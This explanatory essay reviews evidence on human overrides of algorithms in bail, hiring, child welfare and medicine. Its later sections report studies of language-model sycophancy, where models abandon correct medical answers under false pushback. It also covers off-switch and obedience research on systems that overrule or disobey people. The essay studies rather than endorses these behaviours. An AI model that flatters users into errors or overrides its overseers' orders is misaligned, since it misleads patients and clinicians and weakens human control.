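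On yes-or-no questions, overriding the model is more accurate than always accepting its answers only if more than half of the overrides are correct. We therefore cannot judge quality from an override rate without knowing the outcomes.

### Judges and a bail algorithm

In bail decisions, it is hard to find out how often judges are right to override an algorithm, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so that outcome is informative only for defendants who were released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this using 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city handled between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, then recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations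 to detain.

A judge may override because she thinks a defendant's risk score is wrong, or because she wants to release more or fewer people overall. Her preferred release rate is partly a matter of values, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own rate. If she released 80 defendants out of 100, they compared her 80 with the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The two groups differ only if she ranks defendants differently from the algorithm, and the better ranking should then lead to less misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests before the case ends.

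The judge will have detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody knows what those people would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges faced similar people. In an invented example, one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90%, and the misconduct rate is 13%. A line through these two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if every low-scoring defendant went free. The researchers fitted lines like this through all 62 judges, using a range of cut-offs for the risk score. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines extended only a little beyond the data.

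Without assumptions about the detained defendants, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. With their method, they estimated 90%, and they kept that figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

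They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but this is less certain. About 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if everyone had been released. If both figures are right, the people the judges jailed would have been less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so chance could easily explain the gap. The 90% figure is much more reliable, and a more cautious version of the method still gave at least 87%.

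Different aims don't seem to explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, for example, but 91% of them did worse even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, but judges who were fairer in this sense also tended to be more accurate.

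### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify this 10% reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared two broader groups. They put a judge in the "high-skill" group unless she had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm. Some high-skill judges were therefore probably worse than the algorithm, but misconduct for the group was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm, while for the low-skill group it was 3.5 points higher.

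The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other group, and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree didn't predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The groups differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people whose files noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although such factors did predict misconduct.

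Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. Dawes's formulas are more accurate than the experts they copy because they leave out this kind of variation.

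In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources when setting bail, and less to race. Consistent with this, they were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on cash bail.

If these conditions, such as treatment for addiction, prevent new arrests, some of the high-skill judges' success came from changing what defendants did rather than from predicting it better. That would still be a good reason to let judges use their discretion, but weaker evidence that they could identify the defendants whom the algorithm had misjudged.

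The judges also had less private information than most experts do. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and involved no questions for the defendant. Much of the information the better judges used was in that report, so an algorithm with more inputs could use it too. The study provides little evidence about overrides by a doctor who has spent half an hour with a patient.

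### Hiring managers and child-welfare staff

Managers who override hiring tests seem to do badly too. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. With the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. But among managers with similar applicants, those with more apparent overrides made worse hires on average. They conclude that managers often overrode the test because of bias or mistakes rather than better information.

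A high override rate was a bad sign in these firms but made no detectable difference among the bail judges. Nobody could have known either fact from the rates alone. The hiring result is an average, so it doesn't mean every exception was a mistake, and how long someone stays in a job is only a proxy for how well they do it.

The best-known example of useful overrides comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and call workers use a learned model's risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) reports that this did less damage because workers could override the model, and that they took the scores into account without following every one.

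According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the call workers could already look up a family's criminal history and past contact with child services before the county introduced the model. They had therefore learned to do the job without a score, and when one looked wrong they could check the records behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that workers without this earlier training would have been more likely to miss something when the score gave no warning.

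The result is consistent with the bail study. A miscalculated score is like a broken leg, because a person who looks at the file can see that something is wrong. The bail algorithm was working as intended, and judges who overrode it had to find real exceptions among thousands of ordinary cases. People may be good at noticing that a model has malfunctioned but bad at improving on one that is working. The same staff could make the county's decisions worse by overriding correct scores, which this study did not test.

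### Ear photographs and 499 disagreements

Medical researchers can count overrides more easily by asking doctors for a diagnosis before and after they see the model's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 doctors in Seoul to decide whether each of 100 eardrum photographs showed a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the doctors diagnosed the same photographs again, this time with the model's answers.

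Doctors' first answers differed from the model's in 499 of 1,300 diagnoses. The doctors then accepted the model's answer in 79.2% of these cases. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the model | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Rejected the model's answer | 34% | 16% | 20% |
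| Right after accepting | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| Right after rejecting | 42% | 47% | 17% |

Senior and junior residents rejected similar shares of the model's answers, but the seniors were right far more often when they did. Professors rejected twice as large a share as the seniors and were right about as often. (These percentages come from only 26 to 48 rejections per group.)

Doctors were right in 33 of the 104 cases (31.7%) where they rejected the model's answer. That figure alone doesn't show that the model did better, because there were three possible answers and both could be wrong. But the published counts imply that the model was right in between 55 and 71 of those cases. If doctors had always accepted the model's answer, they would have been right in 434 to 450 of the 499 disagreements, instead of 412.

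So the doctors rejected the model's answer too often. But in 13 of the disagreements, a doctor switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Some professors, for instance, changed a correct "neither" to a disease after seeing the model's answer. Telling doctors to trust the model more would prevent many of the wrong rejections but make this second mistake more common.

The doctors' inconsistency also mattered. In another 33 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and matched the model's, but the doctor gave a wrong answer three months later.

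### What a test on old photographs cannot show

The doctors in the test had almost no information that the model lacked, because they saw the same still image and couldn't examine the ear themselves, test the patient's hearing or ask about symptoms. In a clinic, what doctors learn from these checks would give them their best reasons to override the model, so the study probably understates how useful overriding can be.

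The reference standard also favoured the model. Two ear specialists labelled every photograph, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed, without recording how many they threw out. This removed many of the hardest images. The model had learned from labels made in the same way, so it had learned how these specialists distinguish one diagnosis from another. Some of the professors' "errors" could be reasonable disagreements with the specialists.

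Every doctor worked first without the model and then with it, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The doctors spent a median of three seconds on each photograph in both sessions, and no patient would suffer from a mistake. A doctor who has to operate on the ear might look longer. The photographs included no entirely normal ears, which would be common in ordinary practice and would give the model more chances to raise false alarms.

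### When the evidence contradicts the model

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. To detect it, researchers need cases where the output is wrong and the person can find that out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, created such cases in two experiments with 223 physicians in total, recruited online.

Each physician decided whether to give 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease a drug that the instructions described as unproven. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was false, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

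| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

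In the first experiment, the physicians gave a useful drug to too few of the "less sensitive" patients. In the second, they concluded that a useless drug worked fairly well, and better for one group than the other.

The physicians' treatment choices made the AI's false classification look true. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 19 out of 30 would have recovered, against 14 out of 30 in the other group. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group. The asthma pattern was misleading for a similar reason, since the patients' label had influenced their treatment.

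This excuse is weaker for the second experiment. On average, physicians left 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered. The physicians had plenty of evidence that patients did just as well without the drug, but still rated the drug 47.2 for that group.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the AI, because no physicians worked without labels or with labels from a human colleague. The same researchers had earlier found a similar pattern in members of the public. Previous work also shows that people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover by themselves. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about a disease to rely on a classification she assumes someone has validated. That might justify following the labels at first, but it is a poor reason to rate the drug so highly after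 60 patients.

In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was less reliable did not follow its labels noticeably less often. Asking physicians whether they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to predict whether they will follow it.

People can also follow a recommendation without being persuaded by it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions. If a defendant commits a crime after release, for example, a judge who followed the recommendation may find it easier to defend her decision.

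### What cardiologists say they would do

A doctor who disagrees with a model can look for more evidence before choosing between the two answers. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026) asked 61 British heart specialists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted their diagnosis of coronary artery disease, which narrows the arteries that supply the heart. They most often said they would order more tests. Many said they would ask a colleague or review the patient's records, and a few said they would do nothing further.

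The specialists also said how confident they would need to be in their own diagnosis to ignore the tool. The average was 69% if they had found disease and the tool had not, and 65% if the tool had found disease and they had not. Those with more confidence in AI wanted to be surer of their own diagnosis before ignoring the tool, but this was statistically clear only when the specialist had found disease.

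Seeking more evidence is often the best response, as it was for the patient with a 20% risk in the earlier example. But extra tests cost money, and an unnecessary test of the heart's arteries can do harm. How much extra testing a tool causes depends on how often it disagrees with doctors. Mahdavi and colleagues examined this for EchoGo Pro, a system that reads ultrasound scans of the heart under stress, using data from 854 patients in a British trial.

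| | System: high risk | System: low risk | System rejected the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist: disease | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Cardiologist: no disease | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Cardiologist: inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The system agreed with the cardiologists about 512 patients (60%). It rejected 222 scans because of poor image quality, though the cardiologists could interpret nearly all of them. When both gave a definite answer, they agreed 82% of the time.

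Most of that agreement was about healthy patients. The system, the cardiologist or both found disease in 151 patients with usable scans, but both found it in only 38. If cardiologists ordered another test after every disagreement, they would retest 113 patients, about one in eight of those in the study. Disagreement was more common among patients with diabetes, high blood pressure or known heart disease. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that this is because the system uses only images, while the cardiologist also knows the patient's history. If so, cardiologists would have a reason to override the system, but the study had no independent diagnosis to show which of them was right.

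The survey asked about hypothetical cases and AI tools in general, not EchoGo Pro. Specialists who say they would investigate every conflict may not do so at the end of a busy clinic. The physicians in Vinas's experiments would probably also have said they would take notice if patients' recoveries contradicted the AI.

### Do people and models do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. It also did worse on decision tasks than on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

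This may be because a person who works with a much more accurate model has to choose her overrides very well to be right in more than half of them. When she is more accurate than the model, she has more of its mistakes to correct and is probably better at recognising them.

The ear study follows the same pattern. With the model's help, professors improved from 78.7% to 89.7%, senior residents from 65.0% to 93.8%, and junior residents from 54.4% to 86.6%, but the model alone scored 95.0%. The professors, who were the most accurate without help, did worse than the senior residents when both had it, perhaps because they rejected more of the model's answers. On one secondary question, whether part of the eardrum had been sucked inwards, senior residents with the model scored 99% and the model alone 98%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

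In all of these comparisons, the person makes the final decision. Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues reversed this arrangement in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*. They used records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Experts estimated the risk without seeing the model's prediction. The researchers then gave the model a representation of the experts' judgement as one more input, and the model learned from the data how much weight to give it.

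The combined model predicted better than either the experts or the best model without their input, even though the experts were less accurate than that model. With this approach, an expert can't spoil a good prediction by rejecting it, and her opinion gets little weight if it has predicted poorly in the past. Dean and colleagues show that the benefit shrinks when the experts' estimates closely match the model's or are only weakly related to patients' outcomes.

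In their result, the experts' judgement may help in the way a good prior does, by adding information about which facts experienced people consider important to a model with only 1,537 cases, rather than by adding private information about individual patients. Their mathematical description treats that judgement as a function of the recorded facts about a patient, much like Dawes's formulas that copied experts. Such a function can't include something that only the doctor at the bedside has noticed, so somebody would still need to be able to override the prediction for a patient with a broken leg.

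## What do language models do when an expert contradicts the evidence?

In the ear study, doctors could change their diagnosis after seeing the model's. A language model can also change its answer after seeing a doctor's, which the model in that study couldn't do. If a physician writes that its answer is wrong, it may correct a real mistake or abandon a right answer. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with the user at the cost of accuracy.

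Unlike the heart attack model, which learned from test results, a language model learns mostly from what people have written, so nearly all its medical evidence is testimony. Some of that testimony reports careful trials, and some only repeats what others have written. A claim that appears in a thousand documents may go back to one small study. A physician who contradicts a language model is therefore often disagreeing with other writers rather than with data, and her objection is one more piece of testimony. It deserves some weight, but the usual way of training these models can make them agree with her whether or not she is right.

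### How ratings can reward agreement

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, which works roughly like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
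3. They adjust the language model until its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Raters aren't told to favour agreement, but a rater who can't check a medical answer has to judge it by other qualities, and an answer that supports the user's opinion may seem better. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's rating data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

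Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In a common form of RLHF, the odds that the model gives one answer rather than another change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty in the third step. Suppose raters compare a wrong answer that agrees with the user and a correct one that doesn't, and pick the wrong one 55% of the time. The standard reward model then scores the wrong answer higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the model originally gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, it will give it 45% of the time when β is 0.1, and 86% of the time when β is 0.05.

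*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix this, because asking which response is better mixes quality with agreement. That seems right for questions the raters can't check. But if they had the verified answer and picked the correct response just 55% of the time, wrong answers would fall from 10% to about 1.5% by the same calculation with β at 0.1.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the evidence linking RLHF to sycophancy is mostly observational and doesn't clearly separate the possible causes. One well-known failure is consistent with RLHF contributing to sycophancy: in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals.

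### When the physician is wrong

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models yield to false medical claims. The researchers took 500 questions with verified answers from American government health websites. For each question, a language model wrote a plausible claim that contradicted the verified answer, and a physician checked it.

A simulated user then made the claim, either in the opening question or after the model had answered correctly. The user posed as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson, and cited an invented journal article, an invented expert consensus, or nothing. The physician's version began "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that". In half the trials, the model also had the verified answer in its system prompt, the instructions a developer supplies before the conversation starts. The researchers tested every combination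 ten times on five models that hospitals could run on their own computers, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

| Share of trials in which the model yielded | Claim in the opening question | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| User is a layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| User is a nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| User is a medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| User is a physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |
| No source | 2.0% | 8.7% |
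| One invented article | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Invented expert consensus | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Verified answer not in the prompt | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| Verified answer in the prompt | 1.3% | 6.3% |

After answering correctly, models yielded to users identified as physicians nearly twice as often as to laypeople. Giving physicians more weight is reasonable, since they are right about medicine more often. But the models could not verify users' identities, and every objection to their answers was false, so the experiment could measure only the harm from deferring. The models also yielded to medical students more often than to nurses, which is hard to justify.

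Citing invented sources, such as a forged guideline, made a false claim more persuasive than a bare assertion in the opening question, but less persuasive once the model had answered. The models examined the sources more closely in their written reasoning when the sources came after an answer, which may explain the difference.

Rates varied widely between models. After a correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B yielded in 0.4% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B yielded in 14.1%, and in 20.8% when the user posed as a physician. GPT-OSS-120B also graded all the responses, including its own, but it agreed closely with human raters on a sample of 480. The choice of questions affected the rates even more than the choice of model, so another set of questions could give very different results. Ping and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fanous and colleagues in which false claims misled models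 more when they appeared in the opening question than when they came later.

Users can cause this failure without claiming any expertise. In one example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Gemma-3-27B started with the correct diagnosis but replaced it within one turn when the patient believed he had "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had made up.

Newer models still have the problem, though to very different degrees. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to problems in statics, the engineering study of forces on structures at rest. Each solution came with a question from a student who insisted that the work was wrong.

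| | Solved the problem alone | Confirmed the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |

GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 24% of the correct solutions, but some of those rejections may be due to weak engineering skills rather than sycophancy, since it failed more than a third of the problems when working alone. Sycophancy is clearest when a model solves a problem and then rejects a correct solution to it. The models differed more in how well they resisted the student's objection than in how well they solved the problems, so a hospital can't assume that the most accurate model will also be the best at resisting objections.

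### Refusing a sound correction

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on most tests of sycophancy, even though it would also fail to correct a real mistake that a physician pointed out.

*Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) measured sycophancy and stubbornness on multiple-choice questions. More accurate models were generally less sycophantic. But GPT-5 on its "minimal" setting, which had a high stubbornness index of 0.76, was the only model that both did badly at first and did not change its answer when given the correct information.

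Objections that contain no new information are a harder test, because the model has to find its own mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such objections made models abandon correct answers but didn't repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between harm and correction depends on how much a model can write before it answers again, and that these objections did help models correct themselves when they had room to reason. A hospital that limits its system to one-line replies may therefore make it worse at using a doctor's objection.

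One failure can also follow the other. *Flattery in Motion* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about videos, scored how readily the models accepted a correction. The average score was 22.75 when a user's strongly worded false statement had caused the mistake, and 4.26 when the prompt had led the model to endorse the falsehood explicitly. If medical models behave the same way, a colleague could find it hard to correct a physician's false claim later in the same conversation.

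### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Hospitals often give a language model documents, such as a guideline or a specialist's note, that may contradict what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from contradictions between the supplied documents and from cases where the model's answer changes when the question is reworded.

Models are much less likely to follow a document when they have firmly learned the fact in question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models that could answer from either what they had learned or a document. Each step up in a fact's popularity, on a logarithmic scale, cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%. The Llama model followed the document 85% of the time for the facts it had learned least firmly and 54% of the time for those it had learned most firmly. When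 several documents disagree, models tend to prefer the one that matches what they learned.

How well models handle a conflict also depends on the task and on how plausible the document is. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when they had to give answers that contradicted their learned knowledge, even when the task was to follow the supplied text. When the task called for learned knowledge instead, models still did worse if the text contradicted it, though implausible texts had less effect.

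When a document makes a general claim that contradicts well-known facts, it is sensible for a model to rely on the facts, because the document is probably wrong. This makes less sense for a note about one patient. Suppose nearly every textbook recommends fluids for sepsis, but a nurse's note says that this patient's kidneys can't handle them. The textbooks' agreement is no reason to doubt the note, but it may make the model less likely to follow it. The experiments tested general facts rather than bedside notes, so hospitals would need to check whether this risk is real.

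Developers can't easily correct the balance by adjusting one part of the network. Researchers have identified components that seem to favour either the learned answer or the supplied one, but *Memory vs. Context?* describes work by Li and colleagues in which these components switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave. According to Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026), Anthropic released its constitution for the Claude models on 21 January 2026.

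In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with "the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and Anthropic considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy.

The rules on action are much stricter. Claude may carry out a request while voicing disagreement, or openly decline to help. Even if it is confident in its reasoning, it may not undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, for example by resisting an instruction to stop. So Claude could tell a physician that a dose looks dangerous and refuse to draft the order, but it couldn't draft the order and secretly change the dose.

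OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Infobae reports that the model should approach questions objectively and must not treat its guess about what users would like to hear as a sign that they want a slanted answer. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* adds that the model should be open about what it does and doesn't know. In a dispute with an expert, these rules support the same approach as Anthropic's, though Anthropic's refer more explicitly to official bodies.

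OpenAI also separates advice from action. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that a model acting for a user must stay within the limits they agreed, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests.

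These documents describe aims, and both companies admit that their models fall short. The GPT-4o update broke OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy. The wording of a disagreement also matters, because a physician can easily miss a correction in the middle of a polite paragraph. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) studied responses to factual errors in five languages and found that they were often ambiguous and ineffective.

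### What the remedies cost

Putting the verified answer in the prompt has the best-measured benefit. In Ping's experiment, it reduced how often models yielded to a false claim from 3.7% to 1.3% when the claim was in the opening question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when the claim followed a correct answer. The second comparison may understate the benefit because it includes only trials that began with a correct answer, and supplying the answer probably added questions the model would otherwise have got wrong. After adjusting for differences between questions and models, the researchers found that the odds of yielding were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer. Some models still abandoned a correct answer given in their instructions, and in practice someone has to find and verify that answer first.

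The users in that experiment were never right, so the experiment can't show whether the remedy also makes models reject good corrections. This would matter if, for example, a physician objected to 100 of a model's answers, 40 of them right and 60 wrong.

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept, out of 40 | 28 | 38 |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 60 | 48 | 30 |
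| Right at the end, out of 100 | 76 | 68 |

The remedy cuts sycophancy from 30% to 5%, but the physician ends up with eight more wrong answers. It could have helped if most of her objections had been mistaken.

One way to reduce sycophancy is to find a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to it and suppress that direction while the model runs. *Room to Reconsider* cites a finding that this also reduces agreement with users who are correct. The paper reports a similar effect on models' correction of their own mistakes, and the size of that effect depends on how long a reply the models can give.

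Other remedies lack comparable figures. *Not One Belief* cites work in which training on simple artificial examples reduced sycophancy, but that reduction doesn't show how many sound corrections the model would reject. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing RLHF so that it can't increase agreement with the user's stance. The model would keep any sycophancy it had before RLHF, and if the limit also applies when users are correct, it could block useful agreement. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) uses a better test for instructions against sycophancy, because it checks whether correct answers stay correct once the instruction is added.

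Ideally, a model would keep its first answer only when that answer was right. *Room to Reconsider* points out that this is limited by how well the model can tell when it is right. Language models can do so to some extent, but Hobor and colleagues found that they are often overconfident.

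## When may a system overrule a person?

When a language model does not change its answer after a physician disagrees, she can still ignore it. Other systems can delay or block her actions, or act without her. These systems can do more harm when they are wrong, so a hospital needs better evidence before using them.

### From a prediction to an action

Systems intervene to different degrees.

| What the system does | Example | What the person can still do |
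|---|---|---|
| Shows a prediction | Call workers in Allegheny County see a risk score | Ignore it |
| Gives a warning | Epic's model alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis | Dismiss it |
| Requires a second opinion | In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, a high risk score sent a mammogram to a second radiologist | Make her case to a colleague |
| Blocks an order | Hospital computers in Philadelphia refused to process a dangerous pair of drugs | Ask a pharmacist to lift the block |
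| Acts alone | UpDoc tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take | Change the limits it works within |

Blocking an order can cause harm even when the danger it guards against is real. A computer ordering system in Philadelphia stopped clinicians from combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect and can cause bleeding. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a trial of the block with 1,981 clinicians. Clinicians gave up the combination after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of similar orders in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed drugs that four patients needed. The system followed a fixed rule, but a learned model that blocked orders could cause the same delays.

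People usually set limits on systems that act alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* explains that clinicians choose the targets and limits for UpDoc, which can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help. Utah has gone further by piloting autonomous prescribing (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Politico reported in January 2026 that the pilot covers prescription renewals, and that physicians check the first 250 in each class of drug.

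### Why an uncertain system should ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives a formal argument for leaving decisions to people. In the game, a system has a possible action that a person may or may not want. It can act at once, propose the action and let her stop it, or do nothing, which is worth 0.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the action is good and worth +10, and a 30% chance that it is bad and worth −20. Acting at once is worth

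0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average, so a system that couldn't ask anyone should act. But a person who always recognises a bad action would stop it, which turns the loss of 20 into 0. Asking her is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

If she gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, so the system should ask even someone who is wrong 40% of the time.

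She can be this unreliable only because acting at once is barely better than doing nothing. If the gap were larger, she would have to be much more accurate.

| | Acting at once | Asking | Asking is better until *e* reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% |
| Asking causes a delay that costs 3 | 1 | 4 − 13*e* | 23% |
| The action is 95% likely to be good | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 10% |
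| A bad action can be undone, so it costs only 2 | 6.4 | 7 − 7.6*e* | 8% |

The system needs accurate probabilities to use this rule, because an overconfident system will overrule people in cases where it should ask them. Suppose it is 95% sure that the action is good, but the true chance is still 70%. It calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and that asking someone who is wrong 20% of the time is worth 7.4, so it acts without asking. In fact, acting is worth 1 and asking would have been worth 4.4.

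The argument also fails if the person approves whatever the system proposes. She then blocks no actions, good or bad, so asking her is worth 1, the same as acting at once. Automation bias can therefore make human approval worthless even when it is formally required.

### When disobedience pays

In the off-switch game, the person knows what she wants, apart from occasional mistakes, and the system decides only whether to consult her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what a system should do after a person has given an order. The system learns her preferences from a series of orders. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own aims, so a system that has learned those aims can serve them better by disobeying some orders.

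This works only if the system has an adequate model of what the person wants. In their simulations, a system whose model left out something she cared about could do worse than one that always obeyed. They conclude that systems should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

A system might learn from past orders that doctors send patients home once they are medically stable, but have no information about who lives alone. If a doctor keeps a stable patient in hospital because nobody can look after him at home, the system will treat her order as a mistake. It may do so with high confidence, because nothing in its model represents her reason. So a hospital can't rely on the system's own uncertainty to determine when the system should defer, and has to set some of the limits itself.

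### Would a doctor make the system worse?

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone will probably outperform physicians, including those who use AI, at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the four expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

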